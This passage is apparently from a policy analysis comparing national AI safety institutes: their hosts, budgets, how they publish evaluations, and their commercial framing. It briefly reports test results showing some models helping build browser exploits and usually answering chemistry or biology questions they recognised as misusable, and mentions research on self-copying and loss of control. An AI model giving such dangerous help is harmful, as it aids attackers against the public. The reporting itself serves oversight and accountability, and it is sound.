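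In June, 이나연 reported that unnamed people in the industry thought the institute had felt burdened by the prospect of revealing a gap between the big foreign models and Korean ones, including those in MSIT's project. But two months later the ministry itself published a performance gap. They could still be right about safety, since a poor safety result would be harder to use as an argument for more processors.

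MSIT has defended the record by telling Money Today that governments very rarely publish evaluations of commercial models. By its count, Britain had published only two, both jointly with the United States, and Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France and Australia had published none. The British count looks too low, because the same article describes a British report on how an OpenAI model attacked a simulated company network. But MSIT is right that South Korea is one of many countries that publish little.

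### "Unless the company refuses"

In June, Kim promised that the institute would publish as much as possible about its safety evaluations from then on unless the company refused, though it might withhold some models' names at a company's request. This improves on publishing nothing, but the exception is large because companies with the worst results are the most likely to refuse.

Suppose the institute tests ten models, and six do well and four do badly. The developers of all six good models agree to publication, but only one of the other four developers does. The public then sees seven accurate reports, six of them good, which makes it look as if 86% of the tested models did well when only 60% did.

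The institute could correct much of this without breaking confidentiality. If it published the number of refusals, three in this case, readers would know that the true share of good results lay between 60% and 90%. If it also named the companies that refused, developers with middling results would have a reason to agree, because customers might otherwise assume the worst about them. Kim's statement mentioned neither step.

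It also covered only future evaluations, which leaves most of the 42 earlier ones without public scores. Kim said what happens when a company objects to publication, but not what happens when MSIT does.

The exception makes least sense for state-backed models. An ordinary company can argue that it gave the institute access voluntarily. But a team in MSIT's contest depends on public processors, and the ministry could require it to accept publication in return, so the team can refuse only if MSIT allows it.

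### Is confidentiality enough to explain the silence?

Company confidentiality is the obvious innocent explanation, and a strong one. The institute needs developers' cooperation, which Kim has said is hard to get, and publishing a damaging score about one company could make others less willing to cooperate. The joint report appeared two days before the memorandum with OpenAI, when the institute had good reason to be tactful. Some details, such as a working method for getting around a model's safeguards, could also help attackers.

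Confidentiality is a weaker explanation when anyone can use the model. All 42 models in MSIT's count were already public when the institute tested them. A benchmark score for a public model need not reveal anything about its design, and a developer can't withhold access to a model that anyone can download.

The institute and the ministry have named foreign models before. Slides by the Korea AI Safety Institute identify Meta's Llama 3 as the model in the international network's first joint test. In the Kakao announcement, MSIT also reported that Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 had scored worse than a Korean model. Meta and Mistral may have agreed to this, though that would be unusual. If nobody asked them, then confidentiality did not stop MSIT from publishing poor results when the comparison favored a domestic company.

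Companies readily publish good safety results. In August, Kakao announced that two of its small Kanana-2 models had beaten Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen on Kakao's own safety testing platform, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*.

The institute's handling of bad results for foreign models would help tell the two explanations apart. If the institute is protecting its relations with companies, it should be quiet about bad results for foreign and Korean models alike. If it is protecting its ministry's project, it should be quiet about bad results for state-backed models but relatively open about those for foreign ones.

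The June report fits the first explanation better. It covered global models, and the institute withheld their names even though naming them would not have harmed MSIT's project. The Kakao comparison is weak evidence against this explanation, since it involved two old models. The wish to keep companies cooperating probably explains most of the silence about foreign models. It is a much less convincing explanation for the silence about state-backed models, whose developers could not easily withdraw.

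There is no known case of a state-backed model with a bad safety result whose developer was willing to have that result published. Such a case would be the most informative, because company confidentiality could not explain a failure to publish.

### Interference or only the opportunity for it?

Showing that MSIT interfered would require an instruction to delay a report, a draft that changed after officials read it, or testimony from a tester who had been told to stop. None of these has become public, and it would be unfair to treat the missing safety scores as proof of interference.

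MSIT clearly has the opportunity to hold back a bad result, and an official might only have to leave it out of a press release. The ministry runs the project, oversees the institute and handles much of the institute's contact with the public. It announced the Kakao results in 2025 and explained the institute's testing record in August 2026.

The institute could also hold back without any pressure. Its managers know which ministry reviews their budget and which project the minister cares about most. They might choose milder tests for the national models, or decide that a worrying result needs another few months of checking. TEPCO's executives did something similar when they responded to an alarming tsunami estimate by requesting more research. Lawmakers would find no order behind such decisions, which can look exactly like ordinary scientific caution and sometimes are.

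The institute has asked the government for a sealed testing facility that domestic companies can share, where a misbehaving agent cannot reach outside systems. The facility would help companies find faults early. But a company that tests its own model there will probably expect to keep the results private, which could make it harder to separate the institute's services to companies from its duty to report on them publicly.

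### Japan and Singapore have barely faced the question

In Japan, the institute has so far mostly helped companies test themselves. The Japan AI Safety Institute's report for 2025 lists activities such as guides, evaluation software and joint tests with other countries, but no evaluation of a named Japanese model. As far as the public record shows, the institute has therefore had no results to publish or withhold about the models that METI subsidises through GENIAC.

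Developers also help shape the Japanese tools. The task force that advises on the evaluation software includes NTT and SB Intuitions, SoftBank's model developer, according to Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書（2025年度版）* (2026). It aims to avoid both unsafe AI and AI that is safe but so inconvenient that nobody wants it. Developers know where systems break, so their advice is useful, but they also have an interest in tests their own models can pass.

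Japan released the testing software and its test data as open source, which provides one safeguard if the institute doesn't report bad results. A university or newspaper could test a METI-supported model and publish the scores without government permission. This works for ordinary faults but would work less well for dangerous capabilities, which take specialists and often secret test material to assess. Whether the institute can report bad results will soon matter more in Japan, because the national AI plan of December 2025 calls for the institute to evaluate models itself.

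It is hard to tell whether Singapore's overlap between funding models and testing them affects what its institute reports. The institute's summary of its work mentions joint tests with Japan, Canada and South Korea, but no test of MERaLiON, the language model that IMDA supports, or of SEA-LION.

MERaLiON would be a natural model to test for an institute that specialises in testing outside English, because it works in Malay, Tamil, Thai, Indonesian and Vietnamese, among other languages. TechNode Global reported that people had downloaded its first version more than 90,000 times by May 2025. Because a state agency built the model, confidentiality would be a weak excuse for withholding the results. Publishing a safety report that names MERaLiON and gives its scores would be the simplest way for Singapore to show that its institute can criticise a model its own sponsor supports.

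## How do the institutes describe their own purpose?

An institute that depends on a promotion body has a reason to present safety as good for business. The three institutes' founding statements, "about" pages and yearly reports show how far they have done so. These texts name four aims:

- preventing severe harm, such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon
- protecting the public from more ordinary harm, such as fraud or leaked data
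- setting standards for testing
- helping companies sell

All three institutes mention all four somewhere, so the emphasis matters more than the list.

### Japan: innovation in the same sentence as risk

In slides dated 30 June 2025, the Japan AI Safety Institute said it aimed to build a framework that balances "Promotion of Innovation" with "risk mitigation throughout the lifecycle", meaning from a system's design to its retirement. It repeated the phrase in its slides of 1 July 2026. In its March 2026 annual report, it promised to "both address risks and drive innovation in the use of AI".

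The wording around that phrase did change. In 2025 the institute put the AI Guidelines for Business, which METI and the communications ministry write, "at the center" of its priorities. A year later it no longer said this, and it listed the guidelines last among six publications, with a guidebook for chief AI officers first. Its third role changed from collaboration with other AI safety organisations to "Establishment of International consensus". It also replaced six teams with three. One covers security and another covers evaluation and research, but standards and "utilization" no longer have their own teams. This suggests a move towards testing, although the staff may be doing the same jobs under new team names.

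The director, Akiko Murakami, was blunter in her Japanese slides for a benchmark project in May 2026. She gave the institute's purpose as making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI (村上 2026, *JAI-Trust*). She listed three roles for it: to spread products and services that use trustworthy AI; to speed up innovation and make Japan more competitive through international standards; and to head off events that threaten national security, including harm to people's lives and property.

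The English slides published six weeks later leave both competitiveness and threats to life out of the Japan AI Safety Institute's roles, so foreign readers see less emphasis on commerce and danger. The formal definition of AI safety in the institute's yearly report covers fairness, privacy, security and transparency. It counts physical, psychological and economic harm as risks, but doesn't mention weapons or loss of human control.

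### South Korea: from exporters to victims

South Korea's institute named severe risks from the start. Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* reported that the government set it up to respond to AI's technical limitations, misuse and loss of control. Asia Economy's report on the November 2024 opening listed AI weapons, superintelligence and systems that copy themselves as examples of loss of control.

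The director, Kim Myung-joo, also promised companies that day "no obstacles when Korean AI companies go global" and help with "minimizing risk factors that hinder their global competitiveness", where the risk is to a company's sales.

Two years later Kim was talking more about victims. In September 2026 Kim lectured on real cases of harm at an event that MSIT co-hosted (연, 2026, *"몇 명 죽어야 뉴스 나올까" 범죄 악용… 'AI의 그늘' 경계할때*). In the November interview with 김 of ZDNet Korea, Kim said the urgent task was a system that responds at once when AI harms or inconveniences people. The institute plans to open a portal, possibly in early 2027, where the public can report dangerous cases and find the agency responsible. On 12 November the institute and MSIT had launched a group of 80 volunteers who report AI errors. The institute checks their reports, uses them in its research and testing, and passes them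 to the companies concerned.

Kim mainly argued that AI can harm people who never use it. Someone else's agent may delete a file or make a payment that affects them. Kim, interviewed on the day of the national university entrance exam, pointed out that honest candidates lose if others cheat with AI glasses. Kim wanted people to approve any action that is hard to undo and agents to keep records so investigators can tell whether the user or the AI was at fault.

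The institute maintained its promise to companies. Kim said that Korean tests must not add another burden for them, and that the institute wants other countries to accept its results so that companies don't have to repeat similar tests in every market. The change in emphasis may partly reflect the audience, since many guests at the opening came from companies. But the change also involves a portal and 80 volunteers, so it goes beyond tone.

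### Singapore: two meanings of trust

The Singapore AI Safety Institute describes its task as testing AI and "addressing gaps in global AI safety sciences". The same page gives the commercial aims of its host, the Digital Trust Centre (DTC), which are to "enable industry digitalisation" and to strengthen Singapore's status "as a trusted hub in the digital economy". The page presents these aims as aligned with the institute's own.

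"Trust" can mean that a system deserves confidence or only that customers have confidence in it. A country that wants to be a trusted hub benefits from both, and the institute's page doesn't distinguish between them. The Digital Trust Centre comes closer to discussing severe harm on its own page, warning that failures of large companies' models could affect "society, national security, and public safety".

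The DTC's "initial areas of interest" for the institute were testing, safe design, governance and content assurance. The institute tests AI agents and how AI performs in different languages. It now also studies AI's effects on people, such as emotional dependency and a tendency to let AI think for them.

| Aim | Japan | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing severe harm | Heading off threats to national security | Misuse and loss of control | Failures affecting "national security, and public safety" |
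| Protecting the public | Reducing "societal risks" | A portal for reporting harm | Studies of emotional dependency |
| Setting standards | "International consensus" | Test results that other countries accept | "common best practices" |
| Helping companies sell | "drive innovation" | "global competitiveness" | "trusted hub" |

None of the three institutes consistently describes preventing severe harm as its main purpose. The Japanese institute's English texts focus on standards, but its director's slides in Japanese give more weight to commercial aims. The director of South Korea's institute emphasized companies in 2024 and the public in 2026. Singapore's institute gives priority to better testing, while its host wants a trusted digital economy.

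### What "not a regulator" means

In 2024, Kim reassured companies that the institute was "not a regulatory agency" and promised to remove obstacles for exporters. By 2026, Kim was repeating the disclaimer but adding that others should base their release decisions on the institute's results. The institute's powers had not changed, but the role Kim described could now cost a company money.

Some institutes without promotional hosts also disclaim a regulatory role. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It then offered its expertise for technical standards, whereas Kim in 2024 offered help with sales abroad. An institute's promises in place of regulation are therefore more revealing than the disclaimer. The DTC makes no such disclaimer and offers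 "science-based input" to Singapore's work on AI governance.

### What they worked on in 2025 and 2026

| | Guidance, tools and training | Tests and studies | Cyber or biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Guides to evaluation, red teaming, data quality, incident response and the job of chief AI officer; open-source testing software | Joint exercises with the international network; translated safety benchmarks, with Singapore | No tests of its own reported by March 2026, but some planned |
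| South Korea | Assessments for Kakao and the National Assembly before they used AI | 42 models; state-backed models; data leaks by agents, with Singapore | Six evaluators test for both, but few results are public |
| Singapore | Moonshot, an open-source testing tool; regional workshops and red-teaming challenges | Agents in several languages; consistency of AI judges, with Canada; data leaks by agents, with South Korea | None listed |

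The Japanese institute's activities match its description of its purpose. Its yearly report lists its main activities under 20 numbered headings. Roughly sorted, ten are guidance, tools or working groups for organisations that build or use AI, four concern standards, benchmarks or a map of the field, and four are international meetings, exercises and agreements. The other two are reports on attacks against AI systems and on AI's effects on society. None of the 20 is the institute's own test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, although the international network's joint exercises may have covered this.

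Guidance for business can still protect people. A company that follows the red-teaming guide may find a dangerous fault, and the incident-response guide is meant to limit damage. But some of the guidance is as much about business performance as safety. The guides for chief AI officers aim to balance responsible use with "maximizing ROI" (return on investment). The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) includes reputational risks for developers alongside harm to users and society. One goal of the institute's study on certifying AI systems was "formulating a winning scenario for Japan".

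South Korea's institute tests for cyber and biological misuse, so its work focuses more on severe harm than its founding promises suggest. Kim told 김 that cyber tests can no longer consist of separate puzzles. Testers have to watch an AI find a weakness, enter a system and reach its target, which takes longer and needs more computing. Kim also wants private firms to take over some specialist tests, because judging whether an AI helps with dangerous chemicals requires different expertise from judging whether a product gets teenagers addicted. Few results are public, so outsiders see more of the institute's support for companies than of these tests.

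In Singapore, the work fits the institute's stated interest in testing better than its host's interest in digitalisation. Data leaks and failures in local languages are problems for the public that companies also want solved. The DTC lists six research themes for the institute, including harmful content, automated attacks on models and tracing who made a fake. Another theme, giving models "vertical domain knowledge", would make AI more useful to particular industries but not obviously safer. For comparison, the work featured on the home page of Britain's AI Security Institute includes a study of the cyber abilities of freely downloadable models and another of how AI persuades people.

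Japan's institute is now under pressure to do more of this kind of testing. Its March 2026 plans included evaluating the abuse of frontier models and collecting information on AI-driven cyberattacks. The government then rewrote its six-month-old AI plan in response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws. Computer Weekly reported that the June draft expanded the institute's role in evaluating advanced models. The cabinet adopted the revision on 14 July and called for a much stronger institute, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026).

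South Korea's experience may help. In October the Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop, with 30 participants. The South Koreans presented their model evaluations and multimodal red teaming, which attacks models through more than one kind of input, such as text and images (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*).

### Did the hosts shape the wording?

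National policy explains the Japanese institute's wording better than being housed in IPA does. The Cabinet Office describes the 2025 AI law as a way to promote innovation while responding to risks, and cites Japan's slow development and use of AI as one reason for the law. The government's 2025 innovation strategy calls for balancing "the promotion of innovation through AI" and "risk management", which is almost the institute's own phrase. An institute inside the Cabinet Office would probably have used similar language. METI's influence is easier to see in the institute's work, because the institute and the ministry jointly run the study group that updates the business guidelines.

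South Korea's law cannot explain Kim's first promises, since the National Assembly passed it a month later. A likelier source is the ministry's plan for the institute, which made helping domestic companies one of three goals. But politicians above the ministry hold similar views. At a seminar in October 2026, Ha Jung-woo, vice chair of the president's AI strategy committee, said the country had to have safe frontier AI of its own to become one of the world's top three AI powers. *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"* (서효빈, 2026) reported that other speakers wanted the country to catch up before considering a slowdown. The ministry alone therefore can't account for the institute's commercial wording.

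A shortage of frontier developers at home may also matter. Tasuku Kashiwamura, a researcher quoted in Japan Today's *Most high-performance AI models*, noted that most high-performance models come from the United States and China. An institute in a country that mainly uses foreign models has fewer chances to test them before release and more reason to write guides for users. This explains Japan's many guides well but explains its lack of tests for dangerous capabilities poorly, because criminals can use foreign models against Japanese targets just as easily as domestic ones.

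The worldwide turn towards security explains some of the later changes in the institutes' emphasis. In October 2025 Kim told Yoo that safety institutes were moving from hypothetical threats to malicious uses of AI. In December the international network dropped "safety" from its name and became a network for "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". The institutes' hosts stayed the same throughout, so they cannot explain the change in emphasis. But the shift came in 2025, so it cannot explain commercial promises made in 2024.

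The host's influence is clearest in Singapore, where the safety institute describes an existing centre's commercial objectives as consistent with its own. The host's influence is plausible in South Korea's founding statements and weakest in Japan's.

### Is safety a selling point?

Kim's plan for foreign recognition is based on the idea that safety helps exporters. If a buyer's government accepts a Korean test, the seller doesn't have to pay for another one. According to *"한국, AI '모럴 리더십' 잡아야"…안전·신뢰를 수출 경쟁력으로* (정현정, 2026), participants at a newspaper's roundtable in October 2026 went further, arguing that South Korea should treat safety and trust as an advantage in world markets, and not only as a matter of following rules. The participants included an MSIT official and an executive from Upstage, one of the companies in the ministry's contest for national models.

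The institutes' stated purpose is more than public relations. Exporters that depend on a certificate have a reason to want a strict tester, because the certificate is useless if foreign buyers distrust it. Singapore's government has a similar reason, since it wants the country to be a trusted hub and one scandal over a lenient test could damage the reputation it is trying to promote.

But buyers pay mainly for protection against harm to themselves. A bank will pay more for an agent that keeps its customers' data private, but it has little reason to pay more for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen, and the possible victims have no say in the purchase. Kim has likewise warned about people who suffer from AI they never used. An institute that justifies its work by exports will therefore struggle to defend tests that protect only people other than the buyers.

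MSIT itself has not yet treated safety as a major selling point, judging by how little it counted in the scoring of that contest.

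## Do institutes with other hosts fare differently?

The small budgets, missing scores and commercial language of the three Asian institutes may have little to do with their hosts. If institutes with other hosts show the same features, the host is a weak explanation. Britain and the United States are the obvious comparisons because they founded the first institutes and have published the most about them.

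### Promotion in London and Washington

Neither country offers a clear contrast, because both also put their testers under a department that promotes technology. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose first priority is "Growth and Prosperity". DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 (DSIT, 2026) lists five "AI Growth Zones" to attract data centres, £1 billion to expand public AI computing twentyfold, and a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million. Sovereign AI buys shares in start-ups. According to the UK government's plan for the digital sector, its first investment was in Callosum, an AI infrastructure company, and a separate plan backs British firms that develop AI chips. DSIT therefore supports chips, AI companies and safety testing, much as METI does.

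DSIT also measures its success mainly by growth and adoption. Its annual report tracks six indicators of growth, including the number of new start-ups worth more than $1 billion. It tracks one indicator for "technology you can trust", the share of adults who report seeing potentially harmful content online, which has almost nothing to do with testing AI models. A British official who followed these indicators would have as much reason to favour promotion as an official in Seoul.

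The American institute, now called a centre, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose main work is measurement. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers the chip-factory subsidies that Congress approved in 2022. NIST also does promotional work itself. In August 2026 it joined the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up AI innovation (NIST, 2026).

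### Only Britain spends much more

김 reported that the office of Lee Jeong-heon, the South Korean lawmaker who obtained the figures on Korea's evaluators and servers, also compared foreign institutes. In the last column of this table, the British figure comes from the institute itself and the US figure comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

| | Staff | Yearly budget (lawmaker's office) | Yearly budget (other source) |
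|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | About 200 | ₩121.6 billion | £66 million |
| United States | 34, with plans for 80 | ₩23.2 billion | $10 million |

The two American budget figures don't match, since ₩23.2 billion is about $16 million. On either figure, the American centre looks more like the Asian institutes than the British one. It has about as many staff as Japan's institute, and its budget is between 1.6 and 2.6 times that of South Korea's, although the United States has most of the leading developers. Britain's institute is the exception, and its host is at least as promotional as NIST, so an institute with a promotional host evidently doesn't have to be poorly funded.

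The trend in Britain is less encouraging. In its spending plans for 2026–27, DSIT (2026) gave the institute £60 million for research and development, £9 million (13%) less than the year before. The same plans raised capital spending in DSIT's Digital Economy Unit, mainly for AI computing and Sovereign AI, by £150.3 million, two and a half times the institute's research budget. DSIT's only explanation for the cut was that it was in line with the Spending Review, the multi-year settlement that departments agree with the Treasury.

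The annual report lists £240 million for the institute, as part of a research budget for the four years to 2029–30. That averages £60 million a year, so funding would stay at the reduced level while inflation eroded it. The research figures are not firm commitments, and the institute may receive money under other headings, which could explain why its own figure is £66 million. Still, the multitask theory predicts a testing budget that shrinks while promotion grows, and on this measure Britain fits the theory better than South Korea, where safety funding is still rising.

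The two countries differ in how much they fund safety relative to other AI work. Britain's £1 billion for computing and £500 million for Sovereign AI come to about six times the institute's £240 million, whereas MSIT plans to spend 224 times as much on performance and infrastructure as on safety and trust. The comparison is rough because the British sums may cover different years and leave out other AI spending. But the omitted spending would have to exceed £50 billion for Britain to reach the Korean ratio.

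### The report on GLM-5.2

In July 2026 the American centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a detailed and partly unfavourable safety report on GLM-5.2. The Chinese company Z.ai had released this model on 16 June with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a model about six months older.

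One test asked models to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 completed 21.4% of the possible steps, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. It never refused to help on ten tasks from this test. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. But it refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, and none of the publicly known attacks that the centre tried hijacked it when it worked as an agent.

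The centre also checked Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a private software test that the centre had written, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

The centre didn't need Z.ai's permission for any of this, because it downloaded the model and ran it on its own cloud servers. South Korea's institute could do the same with any state-backed model that MSIT's teams release openly. It has less computing power and only six evaluators, but the whole American centre has only about 34 people. A small staff is a poor reason to produce no such reports, though it may limit how many an institute can produce.

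The report is weaker evidence of independence because it showed a Chinese competitor trailing American companies, a result that officials in Washington would be unlikely to mind. An earlier report that it cites, from September 2025, was about another Chinese developer, DeepSeek. MSIT did something similar on a smaller scale when it published scores that put Kakao ahead of Meta and Mistral.

Officials had apparently already begun to restrict what the centre could publish. In *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, Hsiao (2026) described a reported order in June to stop issuing public reports on the abilities of leading models. The GLM-5.2 assessment still came out on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). Perhaps the order did not cover Chinese models, or the centre had permission to finish work in progress. By November, according to ABC News, the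 centre had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had also declined to release key documents on its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with a non-profit group that had sued for them.

Some results still reach the public through a private partner. In October, Scale AI released a chemistry benchmark developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on the benchmark's 600 questions and found that the models usually answered even when they recognised that the information could be misused. A private partner can publish results that a government office will not release. But Scale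 builds testing systems for companies as well as governments, so it has its own commercial interests.

Britain doesn't publish most of its results model by model either. DSIT says that the AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Even if MSIT's count of two published British evaluations was too low, most of the 30 probably have no public report of their own. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* instead uses two years of tests to describe how AI systems in general are changing. South Korea's long list of tested models with few public scores is therefore fairly normal. The Korean case is still unusual because the ministry behind the institute also pays for some of the models and picks the winners.

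### Who sees a model before its release?

Britain has a much clearer lead in access. The AI Security Institute says it tests leading systems before their release, and DSIT reports access agreements with the major frontier developers. According to ZDNet Korea, the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other models in October 2026. By MSIT's count in August, South Korea's institute had tested none of its 42 models before release.

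The American centre also gets access that the public does not. For the GLM-5.2 report, it measured the abilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. In May 2026 Microsoft signed agreements with the British and American bodies to study dangerous abilities and safeguards in its frontier models.

South Korea now has its own agreements with Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, but developers also need a reason to send an unfinished model abroad. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair, said Britain was well placed to lead on international safety standards because of its specialist testing body and its relationship with the American government. Both probably also help Britain get access to unfinished models. Neither moving an institute out of an industry-promotion body nor keeping it there would provide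 these advantages.

### What sets the British institute apart

The AI Security Institute is a unit of DSIT rather than a separate legal body, so legal independence is not the explanation. DSIT names two parts of the department as functionally independent, the Government Office for Science and a council that advises on regulatory reform, but not the institute. In mid-2026 the institute had only an interim director. It would do no better than the Asian institutes on legal personality or protection for its director.

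The UK institute's strongest advantage is probably political. It grew out of a task force that reported directly to the prime minister, and still advertises the backing of the prime minister's office. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. If DSIT ignored a worrying test result, Leung could raise it with the prime minister, whereas Korean testers would normally have to go through ETRI and MSIT to reach the president.

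Direct placement in the department also means that no host body like ETRI stands between the institute and the ministry. DSIT lists the institute separately in the table of research spending it gives Parliament, and it has to explain any change of more than 10%. The 13% cut became public this way, whereas a Korean lawmaker had to ask MSIT for the Korean institute's figures. The official explanation was brief, which shows the limits of this disclosure, but members of Parliament at least know there is a cut to ask about.

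The institute has also succeeded in hiring. It has more than 100 technical staff, and its scientific leaders have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. It says it was designed "like a startup in the government". One likely cause is its high salaries, which the Korean press noticed in 2024, although the institute's website does not explain its pay rules. Interesting work and early access to new models may also attract researchers, and an institute with neither would find it harder to recruit at the same salary.

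Having a promotional host has helped the British institute get computing power. The institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, including the AI Research Resource, which DSIT is expanding as part of its plan for economic growth. The department pays for the machines mainly to help researchers and companies, but the institute's testers can use them too. Lending some of MSIT's new chips to the Korean institute would work in much the same way.

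A prime minister or minister could also give most of these advantages to an institute inside IPA or ETRI. Direct placement is the exception, because it would mean moving the institute out of its host and into METI or MSIT, closer to the officials who promote AI.

### Two institutes drop "safety"

In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. DSIT's *Performance report* said the name reflected a focus on protecting the country against national security risks. In June the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

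The change in Britain affected the institute's name more than its research. In May 2025, the technology trade association techUK (2025) described the institute as still investigating whether AI could cause widespread social disruption or manipulate people's opinions. The institute's current research areas include whether AI systems behave as intended, whether people can control them if they don't, and whether the systems can copy themselves.

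British ministers nonetheless use the language of growth. When the *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that its evidence would help unlock AI's "benefits for growth, better public services and national renewal" while keeping safety central (quoted in Greenberg, *AI Security Institute Reveals Capabilities of Advanced AI*). Britain combines such wording with tests for severe risks, so commercial wording is weak evidence that a host has weakened an institute's work.

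The American centre has changed much more. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, this time as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Its leadership has been just as unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and NIST's director took over temporarily.

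The White House then became more involved in the centre's work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would transfer there and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the centre would soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Supporters thought it might gain influence and money, as the British institute did from its link to the prime minister.

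Both interpretations are plausible, because an institute close to a head of government depends more on what that person wants. A leader who wants strict tests can get the institute computing power, staff and attention within government, while one who finds the results inconvenient can easily stop the tests. The American case also shows that less control by a commerce ministry need not mean more openness, although the reported order to stop publishing came months before the plan to move the officials.

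A law could make sudden changes harder. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill that would write the American centre into law and authorise its funding. South Korea's AI Basic Act shows the limits of such a law, because it protects the existence of a safety institute better than the current one's staff.

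### Why the comparison cannot isolate the host

A fair test would compare institutes that differed only in their hosts. The British institute also differs from South Korea's in its age, political support, computing resources, hiring and relations with American developers, and these differences reinforce one another. For example, developers are more willing to share models with an institute that has good researchers, and that access helps it recruit more of them. With so few countries to compare, no statistical method could separate the host's effect from those of the other differences.

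There are also hardly any institutes without a promotional host to compare them with. Canada's belongs to the federal department for innovation and economic development. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission's department for digital policy, which also supports European AI companies. The Office's legal powers also make it a different kind of body. France comes closest to an alternative. Its national security secretariat, under the prime minister, steers its institute jointly with the economy ministry's department for business. By MSIT's count, France had published no evaluations of commercial models either.

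Changes within one country may be better evidence of a host's effect than comparisons between countries, because more of the other conditions stay the same. If Japan's institute reaches its target of 200 staff while still inside IPA, the host cannot have been the main obstacle to its growth. In the United States, the useful evidence will be whether the centre resumes publication under White House supervision, and whether it then publishes bad results for American models as readily as it did for GLM-5.2.

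## What do critics want changed, and how have governments answered?

On 28 September 2026 Lee Jeong-heon, the lawmaker from South Korea's governing Democratic Party who had obtained the figures on the Korean institute's evaluators and servers, argued that the institute's place inside ETRI limits its hiring and its ability to test models independently. According to 김 of ZDNet Korea, Lee wanted the National Assembly to amend the AI Basic Act to give the institute legal independence, its own budget and control over its appointments.

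Lee mainly argued that South Korea needed to add testers and computing power, as other countries were doing, to meet threats that had already become visible. In 김's account, Lee cited no case of ETRI or MSIT interfering with a test.

### Would the power to hire bring in more testers?

ETRI's president, Bang Seung-chan, had been optimistic about recruitment. In June 2024 Bang said the new institute would look for a leading scholar as its director, and hinted at Ha Jung-woo, who then ran an AI centre at Naver Cloud. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*, the government had just relaxed its rules for public research institutes, making it easier for them to attract talent.

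Two years later only six people were testing models, so looser rules were not enough. A lack of money is probably part of the reason. Hiring twenty more evaluators at ₩200 million each a year, roughly what large Korean companies pay AI staff with bonuses, would cost ₩4 billion, or 45% of the institute's 2026 budget. Control over appointments helps little if the institute can't afford the salaries, so Lee's demands about hiring and money depend on each other.

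Trained people are also scarce. Park Ji-hwan, who heads the Korean company ThinkforBL, told 김 that South Korea has programmes to train specialists in AI, chips and security, but no proper one for people who assess whether AI can be trusted. ThinkforBL runs such courses and would gain from a programme, but Park's point is still a problem for Lee's proposal, because a legally independent institute would recruit from the same small group.

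### Nine bills about other things

It is unclear whether Lee has followed up the proposal with a bill. Other lawmakers were already proposing amendments to the Act, and introduced nine between 22 June and 3 August, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. By 7 August, seven had gone to the Assembly's science and ICT committee, on which Lee sits, and the other two were open for public comment.

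Kim Hyun's bill would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do. Chae Hyun-il's would require public bodies to carry out security reviews before they use AI. Jeon Jong-deok's would classify as "high-impact" any AI that assigns work or manages staff. Other bills would relax or clarify the labelling rules. None of the bills that 안 described would change the safety institute's legal status.

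A bill from Kim Sung-won, of the opposition People Power Party, could worsen the dual-mandate problem. It would have the state designate and manage AI models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. MSIT administers the Act, so it would presumably run this system too. It might then have to decide whether to designate a model it had funded, relying on tests by an institute it oversees. The bill would strengthen safety law, but it would also make the institute's independence more important.

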